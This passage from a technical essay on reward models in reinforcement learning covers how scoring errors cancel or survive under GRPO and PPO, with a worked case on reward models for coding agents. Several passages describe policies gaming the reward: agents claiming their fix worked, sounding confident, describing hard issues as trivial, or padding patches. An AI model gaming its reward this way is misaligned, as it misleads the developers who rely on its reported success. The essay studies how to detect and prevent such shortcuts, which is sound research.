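| Responses from other prompts (Liu and colleagues) | Output-only | 3.4 times as many training pairs | 80.6 to 84.2%, with a loss on reasoning |
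| Priority for pairs with a small prompt-free gap (Mao and colleagues) | Output-only | Scoring each pair under several prompts | 72 to 82% |
| Reweighting with a text-only model (Li and colleagues) | Any shortcut that works without the image | A second model during training | 68.1 to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets |
| Rubric-based edits and ties (Srivastava and colleagues) | Output-only, and interaction shortcuts where the edits contradict them | A capable language model to write the edits | 81.2 to 87.8% |
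| Reconstructing the prompt (Lu and colleagues) | Output-only | An autoencoder and a decoder, and lower accuracy on safety | 83.2 to 86.8% |
| Removing a direction after training (Fein and colleagues) | Known, simple output-only features | A small set of contrasting examples per feature | Correlation with length falls from 0.10 to 0.04; sycophancy remains |

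## Testing the reward model in reinforcement learning

Some errors will remain in the reward model's scores however well the builder repairs the data, but not all of them affect the policy. Most current methods turn each score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better an output scored than expected. An update then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, so a context error affects the policy only if it changes the advantages.

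### What cancels

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of group-relative reinforcement learning, samples several outputs for one task. It subtracts their average score $\bar r$ from each score and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose four patches for one issue deserve scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Suppose the reward model then adds 10 to every score because the issue sounds easy. The scores become 11, 12, 14 and 15 and the average becomes 13, but the advantages stay the same. The bonus $b(x)$ cancels, as it did in the Bradley-Terry loss on same-task pairs.

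Doubling all four scores wouldn't change the advantages either. It would double them under Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction but drops the division, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score, and subtracts that prediction rather than a group average. How much of the bonus this removes depends on how well the critic has learned it. For example, a policy might write patch A or patch B with equal probability, where A deserves 1, B deserves 0, and the reward model adds a bonus of 10 to both. Each sample pushes the policy by half the advantage, which is the score minus the critic's prediction. With no critic, the advantage is the full score, so sampling A pushes the policy towards A by 5.5, and sampling B pushes it towards B by 5. The average push is 0.25 towards A, the same as without the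 bonus, but any single update is mostly noise.

If the critic predicts 8, the two pushes shrink to 1.5 and 1. If it predicts 10.5, both samples push towards A by 0.25, so there is no noise. An imperfect critic therefore makes training noisier without changing its average direction, although PPO's other approximations can turn some of the noise into bias.

### A scorer that has learned only difficulty

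A reward model that has learned only to predict task difficulty gives all four patches the same score. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy gets no signal from the task, rather than a wrong one. Exact pass/fail rewards have the same limitation when all attempts in a group pass or all fail, as *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) notes.

In practice, a network's scores are never exactly equal. If they are 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99, the standard deviation is 0.007. GRPO then gives the top response an advantage of 1.41 for a score only 0.01 above the mean, which is a larger advantage than the best patch got in the first example. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in GRPO's updates grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found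 that removing the division by the standard deviation made responses better and more varied when a Bradley-Terry style reward model supplied the scores.

Random differences in score should average out over many tasks, but a slight preference for longer patches would not. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, which removes the effect of task difficulty. That preference may then be all that remains, and dividing by a small standard deviation would magnify it. The builder should therefore record how much the scores vary within each group, and consider skipping groups where they hardly vary.

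### Where the bonus still matters

The bonus still affects which outputs are chosen when the builder selects across different tasks, either by keeping the highest-scoring outputs for further training or by accepting every patch above a fixed score.

Mixing rewards from several sources can also cause problems when outputs in the same group get their scores from different sources, because those outputs no longer share the same bonus. In the experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, a response without any code gets a fixed penalty of −0.25, while the other responses get their scores from tests. Adding the scores of two reward models is safe if both score every output, because the outputs still share each model's bonus.

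Suppose a learned scorer replaces those tests and scores three patches 0, 0 and 1, while a fourth output contains no patch and gets the penalty. The two bad patches each have an advantage of −0.39. If the scorer adds 1 to all three patches because the issue sounds easy, the penalty does not change, and the advantage of each bad patch rises to 0.08. The policy then becomes slightly more likely to write bad patches for easy-sounding issues.

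Cancellation also requires every output in the group to have the same context. An agent that picks an issue from a list, or restates the issue before fixing it, controls part of the reward model's input. It can raise its score by picking issues that sound easy, or by describing a hard one as trivial. The builder can prevent this by assigning the issues and scoring patches against the original issue text. Long conversations are harder to protect, because the agent's earlier messages become context for its later ones.

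### Interaction shortcuts reach the policy

Subtracting an average can't remove a bonus that only some of the outputs receive. The four patches in the earlier example deserve scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The reward model gives a patch 5 extra points for checking for a missing value whenever the issue includes an error message, as it does here. If only the worst patch adds such a check, the scores become 6, 2, 4 and 5. The worst patch then has the largest advantage, 1.18, while the best patch has 0.51.

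In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male. For this test they used 1,737 pairs in which the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored each response under both prompts in the pair. The analysis excluded responses containing racial or gendered words that would have to change with the prompt, so each response it included had the same wording under both prompts.

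The same response scored higher under the white prompt 69.0 percent of the time and higher under the male prompt 73.8 percent of the time. The average differences were 0.243 and 0.236 points, respectively, on the reward model's scale. The size of these differences depended on which prompt the response was written for.

| Prompts compared | Difference for responses to the white or male prompt | Difference for responses to the black or female prompt | Constant preference | Own-prompt bonus |
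|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| Male minus female | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.234 | 0.146 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Let $c$ be a constant preference for the white prompt, and let $b$ be a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. The difference is $c + b$ for responses to the white prompt and $c - b$ for responses to the black prompt, so $c$ is half the sum of these two values and $b$ is half the gap between them.

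The constant preference is harmless under GRPO, even though it is larger than the own-prompt bonus, because it raises the score of every response to the white prompt equally. The own-prompt bonus does affect training. It indicates that the reward model prefers content tailored to the race or gender in the prompt, so GRPO can reward the policy for tailoring its answers. The averages don't show what that content is, or how 0.09 points compares with ordinary differences in quality within a group. They may also understate the bonus, since leaving out responses with racial or gendered words removes the most obvious tailoring.

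Reinforcement learning widened the gap between groups. To measure it, Demir and colleagues took the responses written for one group, swapped the racial or gendered words, and compared them with the other group's own responses under the same prompt. The two sets scored about the same before training, but after training with ordinary GRPO, each group's own responses scored higher than the swapped ones.

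Their remedy adds a penalty for this gap. With $y$ and $y'$ for responses to the two prompts $x$ and $x'$, and $\tau$ for the word swap, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Each bracket compares two sets of responses under one prompt, so the constant preference cancels. A simpler version compares each group's average score under its own prompt, so it can penalise the policy for the reward model's constant preference. Another version averages each response's scores under the two prompts, but a response that scores 10 and 2 then beats one that scores 5 and 5, so the policy can still raise its score by tailoring responses to one prompt.

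Demir and colleagues trained policies for 1,000 steps with each method. All the policies reached a similar reward on held-out prompts that mentioned no race or gender, so the penalty did little harm to helpfulness by that measure. Three language models judged the responses on four criteria, including whether the advice and tone would stay the same for the other group. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four, and the remedy had the highest overall score. The judges agreed only modestly beyond chance, though the comparison averages over many responses.

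The remedy slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it. When training also included prompts where race or gender does matter, the gap between groups on yes/no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO. The policy also got fewer questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently.

The measurement would work for code. A builder can have an agent write patches under two wordings of the same issue, score every patch under both wordings, and calculate $c$ and $b$. If training is group-relative and the same model scores every patch in a group, only $b$ needs fixing.

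### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Accuracy on fixed data predicts best-of-N results fairly well. Across 113 reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. *RewardBench 2* also reports training policies with PPO against 17 reward models, where the relationship was much weaker. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some high-scoring models did badly because they had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

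One reason is that accuracy measures only whether the ranking is right, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be very slow if the scores for each task are close together, however accurate the ranking is. The minimum time for a given improvement scales with the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer.

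One experiment used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality, then compressed its scores so that every ranking stayed correct but the gaps between scores shrank. A policy trained on the compressed scores improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models, the most accurate of which ranked only 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

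The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues deliberately included. They also used RLOO, which compares outputs for the same task but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards. GRPO does, which would undo a uniform compression. The reward model's accuracy matters more in longer runs, because the policy has more time to exploit its mistakes.

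GRPO can still work poorly when a judge gives every output nearly the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built judges that check a response against a list of criteria. On fixed responses to science questions, a judge with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than one with 1.7 billion (0.864 against 0.835 on macro-F1, which weights both verdicts equally). They then used each judge as the reward in otherwise identical GRPO runs. The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge, but only to 0.506 with the larger one.

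Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four responses from late in training and found that the larger judge gave nearly constant scores within every group. This fits the explanation, but 32 responses is a small sample, and the comparison appears to rest on a single run for each judge.

A reward model can also be accurate while relying on a shortcut. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train a policy, the learned reward rose steadily, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. The reward model behind the collapse was more often right for the wrong reason, as a judge would be if it picked the more comforting reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark,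 59.0 percent of its correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, compared with 40.0 percent for the other model.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested in reinforcement learning, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts with both the right choice and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. They tested only a handful of reward models, so the one collapse may account for much of the difference. A written reason also may not be what caused the verdict, which input ablations test more directly.

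As in the robot experiments, accuracy on fixed data can help developers reject a poor reward model, but they need a trial run of reinforcement learning to choose among good ones.

### Running the test

The trial should keep the policy, tasks and training settings the same and change only the reward model, as Xie and colleagues did. Where the true reward is available but slow to compute, as with software tests, a short training run using it shows how much the policy could have learned.

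The builder should first set aside whole families of tasks that neither the reward model nor the policy trains on. For code, this means setting aside entire projects, because a random split of issues would put the same templates and vocabulary in both the training and test data. Different versions of a task also need to stay together, which is why Demir and colleagues kept all variants of a prompt in the same part of their data.

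The trial then needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o graded the final policies, but it had also labelled the judges' training data, so it could make the same mistakes as they do. As a check, members of the research team compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which policy produced each response, and preferred the policy trained with the smaller judge to the untrained one in 72 of them. This supports the claim that training helped, but doesn't test whether the smaller judge was better than the larger one. For code, the measure could be a full set of tests plus a person's review of a sample of patches.

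At regular intervals during training, the builder should score new outputs for the same held-out tasks and plot the learned reward and true quality together.

| Learned reward | True quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The reward model is working so far |
| Rises | Stays level or falls | The policy is exploiting a shortcut |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | The reward was useful at first, and training should stop near the peak |
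| Stays level | Stays level | The scores may barely differ within each task |

Averages over the training tasks are less reliable, because the mix of tasks can change. The coding agents in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* worked on repository tasks, then on slightly harder terminal tasks. If the reward model gave a bonus for easy tasks, the average score would fall after this switch even with an unchanged policy. Training reward can mislead even when a program checks the answers. *CircuitLens* (2026), which compared ways of choosing training problems, found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and accuracy on other benchmarks.

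The builder should also repeat the ablations on outputs from several points in training, because a policy can develop behaviour that no earlier test included, like the spinning arm, or change its wording. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how rewording affects implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more probable it is under a fine-tuned language model than under the same model before fine-tuning. These models ranked all the original responses correctly but only about 2 percent of the paraphrased ones. Standard reward models ranked both sets correctly every time.

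That experiment used only eight handwritten responses, so it exaggerates the problem. But on ordinary chat data, even the standard reward models lost accuracy when the responses were paraphrased or translated. For each checkpoint, the builder can reword and swap the issues, recalculate $b$, and check the rankings within each task against the test results. If $b$ has grown or the rankings have worsened, the builder should pause training to label some of the new outputs.

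## A worked case: reward models for coding agents

Running a repository's tests on one patch can take about a minute, and someone first has to rebuild the repository's software environment. Several groups have therefore trained reward models that score a coding agent's work without running any code. They mostly evaluate these models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 hand-checked issues from real Python projects. The six models compared here all take the issue text as input and are trained on pass/fail test results, so each could have learned to predict how hard the issue is instead of whether the patch is correct.

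### What the models read

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a reward model that takes the issue, the agent's full run and the final patch as input and outputs YES or NO. Later work followed this design. The training data were attempts at issues from SWE-Gym, their collection of 2,438 tasks with working tests. Using the model to choose among 16 attempts per issue raised the share of issues resolved from 20.6 to 32.0 percent. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built a collection of about 8,100 tasks, with issue texts that a language model wrote from the code changes. Their reward model takes the same inputs.

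Shum and colleagues' SWE-RM also reads the whole run, but accepts up to 256,000 tokens. A run that exceeds the limit gets no score. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, only 12.5 percent of runs fit, and choosing the best of 32 attempts resolved 67.4 percent of issues, compared with 74.4 percent at 256,000. SWE-Critix (Hu and Chong, 2026) reads the run too, but writes an analysis before giving a verdict.

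Two groups leave the agent's run out of the reward model's input. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, argue that training on runs ties a reward model to one agent's way of working. Their model, R4P, reads the issue and four candidate patches together and lists the patches it considers correct. It is given nothing else from the repository, but the patches often touch related code, so comparing them can expose a mistake in one.

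*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its model the most help. The model reads the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch known to be correct. It then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect, and sends agents to search the repository for answers.

### Could difficulty predict the label?

In the 90/10 example, a model that reads only the task is right 90 percent of the time even though half of all outputs pass, so balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't remove the shortcut. Most of these groups still balance their data this way. Pan and colleagues used 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed runs, and Jain and colleagues split 5,700 runs evenly. Shum and colleagues kept two successes for every failure. They also dropped issues that no agent had solved, mainly to remove faulty tests. As a side effect, this removes some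 of the issues whose difficulty would predict the label.

Pan and colleagues noticed part of the problem. For a second reward model, built for a different agent, they kept at most two successes per issue to counter what they call "easy-data bias". In the 90/10 example with ten attempts per issue, this cap leaves two successes for each easy issue and one for each hard issue. If the builder then draws an equal number of failures at random, 90 percent of them come from hard issues, and a model that uses only the issue is right 78 percent of the time. Drawing the failures from the same issues as the successes would work better.

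The SWE-Critix data suggest how well a reward model could predict success from the issue alone. Hu and Chong started with 258,000 runs on about 51,000 issues and set aside a fifth of the issues for testing. From each remaining issue with both a success and a failure, they took one of each, which gave 10,390 runs. So only about 5,200 of some 41,000 training issues, or 13 percent, had mixed results. On the rest, the usable runs either all passed or all failed. Some of those issues may have had only one or two runs, but a model that could recognise easy and hard issues would still get most labels right.

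Those 10,390 runs are also the only training data in the six papers with exactly as many successes as failures for every issue. GPT-5.5 compared the two runs for each issue and wrote down what the agent did in each, which mistakes it made and why it succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong then adapted these notes so that each discussed a single run, and trained their model to produce them. Because both runs tackle the same issue, its difficulty can't explain why one failed. But the second training stage, reinforcement learning on about 109,000 more runs, balances successes and failures only overall, so the model can again use an issue's difficulty to predict whether a run succeeded.

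Xu and colleagues balanced their groups of four patches by the number of correct ones, but the exact proportions are unclear from their description. If groups with zero, one, two, three and four correct patches were equally common, a model that could infer only that number from the issue would get 80 percent of its verdicts right by giving every patch in a group the more common verdict. Zeng and colleagues allow up to four failures per success. They train only on examples where a teacher model's verdict matched the test result, but a verdict guessed from the issue's difficulty would also pass this filter if it happened to be right.

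None of the six papers reports the simplest check, a baseline that reads only the issue.

| Reward model | Reads besides the issue | Balance of the training data | Nearest thing to a check on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues | Full run and patch | Equal overall | Cap of two successes per issue, in a second model |
| R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues | Full run and patch | Equal overall | None |
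| R4P, Xu and colleagues | Four patches | By number of correct patches in the group | Accuracy on same-issue pairs |
| SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues | Full run and patch | Two successes per failure overall | Separate plots of scores for eight issues |
| Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues | Patch, reference patch and repository | At most four failures per success | None |
| SWE-Critix, Hu and Chong | Full run | One of each per issue, then equal overall | Same-issue comparisons in the first stage |

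### What the models rely on

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct input ablation. They trained three versions of their reward model and used each to choose among 26 attempts per issue. A single attempt resolved 34.4 percent of issues, and a perfect choice would have resolved 64.4 percent. The version that read the run and the patch reached 42.8 percent, while the version that read only the patch reached 37.6 percent. The third, which apparently read the run without the agent's written thoughts, reached 41.4 percent.

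They conclude that the reward model relies heavily on features such as the agent's thoughts, even though the patch alone determines whether the code is correct. In one example, the model approved a failed attempt at an issue in the SymPy project, and its attention was highest on messages in which the agent said its fix worked. Relying on such messages is an output-only shortcut, which is dangerous in reinforcement learning because an agent can easily learn to sound confident.

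The numbers are weaker evidence of a problem than the example is. If the third version did lack the thoughts, then the thoughts account for only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost by removing the run. The rest comes from commands and their results, some of which are legitimate evidence, since a run shows surrounding code and test output that a patch doesn't. Jain and colleagues also don't say whether the patch-only version still received the issue, so we can't tell from this experiment what withholding the issue would do.

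The best evidence that a reward model can judge patches within an issue comes from R4P. Given one correct and one incorrect patch for the same issue, it chose the correct one 69.8 percent of the time. Estimating difficulty can't help with this choice, because both patches address the same issue. Three general-purpose judges scored between 66.8 and 69.7 percent on the same pairs, so R4P's specialised training brought little advantage here, although it had trained on groups of four rather than pairs.

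Xu and colleagues also removed empty patches and patches that changed only comments or tests, so that R4P couldn't score well by spotting them. R4P may still use length as a shortcut. Its accuracy rose from 70.9 percent on patches of up to 25 lines to 96.6 percent on those of more than 100. Longer patches give the model more to compare, but if they nearly always fail, it could be just as accurate by rejecting them for their length.

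SWE-Critix's headline accuracy is 78 percent, but a model that always answered "pass" would score 66 percent, because 66 percent of the test runs were successes. SWE-Critix also scored 66 percent after its first stage. A fairer measure is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, which the second stage raised from 65 to 75 percent. On the issues from R2E-Gym, the final model's plain accuracy was 62 percent, below the 68 percent for always answering "pass".

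Some of the second stage's gain could come from issue difficulty, since the training data in that stage are no longer balanced within each issue. It could equally come from having ten times as much data. Hu and Chong have released the models and data, and the test issues have about four runs each, so anyone could calculate accuracy within issues. But they split the data by issue, not by project, so a shortcut based on a project's wording would still work on their test set.

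Shum and colleagues' results show that a pooled AUC can poorly predict how well a reward model chooses among attempts at the same issue. On attempts by the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-Gym's reward model had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783. Yet the attempts SWE-RM chose resolved 62.0 percent of issues, while those SWE-Gym's model chose resolved 51.2 percent, slightly fewer than a single attempt (51.6 percent). A model that mostly ranked issues by difficulty would produce this pattern. The 32,000-token limit of SWE-Gym's model might also produce it, because it leaves most of these long runs without a proper score.

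Dockerless gets most of its accuracy from its inputs and less from its searches. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 78.3 without any questions and 81.0 with four (chance is 50). GPT-5.4, given the same issue and both patches but no special training, scored 75.9. Three reward models trained to judge runs without a reference patch scored between 61.0 and 66.7. Access to a correct answer probably explains much of that gap. It may also create an interaction shortcut, in which the model rewards resemblance to the reference. In one encouraging counterexample from Zeng and colleagues, Dockerless gave a score of 0.996 to a correct patch written quite differently from the reference.

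### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers, A and B, that were almost equally good at selection, but reinforcement learning worked with A and collapsed with B. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas group-relative training uses every score in the group.

Suppose an agent makes six attempts at an issue and three of them pass. Reward model A scores the passes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the failures 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Reward model B scores the passes 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the failures 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. Under both models, the highest-scoring attempt passes and the average score is 0.5. But with B, two failures score above the average and two passes score below it, so training makes those failures more likely and those passes less likely.

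Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to this kind of weak discrimination and to poor calibration. B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its calibration error was about three times as large. They also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen issues. A gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B's scores for the two overlapped.

Those eight issues are better evidence than the AUC. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over 32 attempts at each of 500 issues, so at most 0.2 percent of the pass-fail pairs came from the same issue. By the formula for pooled AUC, differences within issues can account for no more than 0.002 of the 0.095 gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from comparing attempts at different issues. Their training method, GSPO, is group-relative and never makes those comparisons.

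The same objection applies to part of the calibration error. Adding 0.2 to every score for an issue makes the scores less accurate as probabilities but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Shum and colleagues derive the harm caused by poor calibration for a simpler method that uses the raw score as the reward, and they expect the result to extend to GRPO. It should extend only to errors that differ between attempts at the same issue.

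It is also unclear what made B worse. A learned from several agents and datasets, with two successes per failure. B learned from one other agent's attempts at issues from a single dataset, with four failures per success. Any of these differences could be responsible.

The finished SWE-RM, trained on about 100,000 runs, did well in both uses. Choosing among 32 attempts raised the share of issues that Qwen3-Coder-Max resolved on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0 to 74.6 percent. For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added its score $s$, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

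$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the run is unfinished.} \end{cases}$$

A failing patch can't score higher than a passing one under this rule, so SWE-RM's score mostly affects the ranking of attempts with the same test result. The agent trained on the combined reward resolved 54.8 percent of issues, compared with 51.8 percent after training on tests alone. On four other benchmarks, the combined reward led by 1.5 to 2.5 points, and SWE-RM's score alone did about as well as the tests alone. Another scorer, which was poorly calibrated, did much worse, reaching 12.0 percent on one benchmark where the tests alone reached 20.0.

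Shortcuts can still do harm under this combination. If all 16 attempts at an issue fail, the differences in reward between finished attempts come from SWE-RM alone, and GSPO, like GRPO, magnifies even tiny differences.

R4P and Dockerless have also replaced the tests entirely in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained a simple agent for under 300 steps with R4P as its only source of reward. True performance rose along with the learned reward, and the share of issues the agent resolved on SWE-bench Verified increased by 10 points to 26.2 percent.

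Zeng and colleagues compared three sources of reward, starting from the same agent each time. They sampled eight attempts per issue and used GRPO, so a bonus for easy issues would have cancelled out.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE's reward model, which reads the run | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
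| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Training with Dockerless as the reward came close to training with the tests, but over only 50 steps even the tests added little, so Dockerless had little room to fall behind. Zeng and colleagues had also used Dockerless to choose the best 4,000 of 16,000 attempts for an earlier stage of training. That selection does compare attempts at different issues, so a bonus for easy issues could have filled it with attempts at those issues. It beat random selection by 2.4 to 3.4 points, but the paper gives no breakdown by difficulty.

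### The missing comparison

None of the papers discussed here trains the same code reward model with and without the issue text, whether the model predicts correctness, code quality or maintainers' decisions to merge a change. So none of them shows how withholding the issue affects transfer. The argument for withholding it from a code scorer rests on the regression, the robot experiments and the other evidence from outside software.

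A builder could train two scorers on pass/fail labels and two on same-issue pairs. The two scorers trained on each kind of data would differ only in whether they read the issue. All four would then rank patches for the same issue, using projects and an agent not seen in training. If removing the issue helped only the scorer trained on pass/fail labels, difficulty would be the likely cause. If it helped both, an interaction shortcut would be more likely. Repeating the experiment with readability ratings would show whether quality and correctness need different inputs.

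Merge decisions would be a poor label for a scorer that can't see the issue. Maintainers reject tidy patches that fix the wrong thing, duplicate other work or add a feature nobody wants.

### Two judges instead of one

Without that experiment, the builder of a code scorer could reasonably train two judges, one for whether the patch resolves the issue and one for how well the code is written.

The correctness judge needs the issue, and it also reads the patch and the surrounding code. It doesn't read the agent's messages, because the policy could learn to claim success. Leaving out command output as well is harder to justify, because the output includes useful test results, but the agent chooses which tests to run and writes some of them itself. Judging by R2E-Gym, leaving out the whole run could reduce selection accuracy by about five points, though the surrounding code might make up for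 part of that loss.

This judge trains on pairs of a passing and a failing patch for the same issue. The main difficulty is getting enough data. Only about 13 percent of the issues in Hu and Chong's collection had both, so the builder needs more attempts per issue, from agents of different strengths.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) show in *Aletheia* that a similar design can transfer. They trained judges on sets of two to five solutions to the same programming problem. Exactly one solution in each set was correct, so a judge couldn't identify it from the problem alone. Random guessing would be right about 32 percent of the time. Their best judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 88.0 percent on new problems and 83.7 percent when stronger models wrote the solutions. Accuracy fell to 66.8 percent when the wrong solutions passed 70 to 90 percent of the tests. These were self-contained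 competition problems, so patches to a large repository may be harder to judge.

Xu and colleagues object to judges that learn only relative preferences because every patch for a hard issue may be wrong, and such a judge will still prefer one. This does no harm when the judge is only selecting a patch, since there is no correct one to choose. In group-relative reinforcement learning, however, it rewards the least bad patch, which may be closer to a solution or may be preferred because of noise. The builder can reduce this problem by running the real tests on a sample of groups and by not dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

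The quality judge receives only the change and the surrounding code, since readability nearly meets the condition for safely withholding context. Reviewers who haven't seen the issue or the test results compare two passing patches for the same issue, so neither correctness nor difficulty can serve as a proxy for readability. Before training, the builder strips issue numbers from comments and replaces revealing file paths.

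Existing data could supplement the reviewers' labels. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected more than 350,000 pairs of code samples for five criteria, including readability and maintainability. They mined many of the pairs from merged changes on GitHub. But some commits that improve readability also change what the code does, so the builder would need to keep only pairs in which both versions behave the same way.

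Each judge then has to pass its own tests, on projects and agents that it never trained on.

| Judge | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Rank patches for the same issue | Clearly more accurate than a version that reads only the patch |
| Correctness | Change one requirement in the issue | A patch that meets the new requirement now ranks above the old favourite |
| Correctness | Rewrite the issue in another project's template | The order of the patches stays the same |
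| Correctness | Add a comment claiming that all tests pass | The score doesn't rise |
| Quality | Compare patches for easy and hard issues that reviewers rated equally | The average scores are about equal |
| Quality | Replace clear variable names with meaningless ones | The score falls |
| Quality | Pad the patch with needless lines | The score doesn't rise |
| Both | Short trial of reinforcement learning | Hidden tests and blind reviews improve along with the learned reward |

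If the correctness judge fails the first test, it is ignoring the issue and needs more pairs in which a patch misses a single requirement. If the quality judge fails the comparison of easy and hard issues, the patches still contain clues to how hard the issue is. The builder should look for the remaining clues and remove them, or balance the data so that patches for hard issues are readable as often as patches for easy ones.

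For reinforcement learning, the builder can add the two scores, with a small weight on quality:

$$R = c + 0.5\,q.$$

Here $c$ is the correctness judge's score and $q$ is the quality score, scaled to between 0 and 1. A difference in quality can change $R$ by at most 0.5. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 in $c$ corresponds to 62 percent confidence, so quality can reverse the order of two patches only when the correctness judge's confidence is below that level.

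A fixed threshold for $c$ wouldn't work, because training on same-issue pairs doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each issue. When every patch for an issue is equally wrong, $q$ decides the ranking of the sums, and the policy learns to write tidy patches that still fail. If no patch in a group passes the sampled tests, the builder should leave out the quality term for that group.
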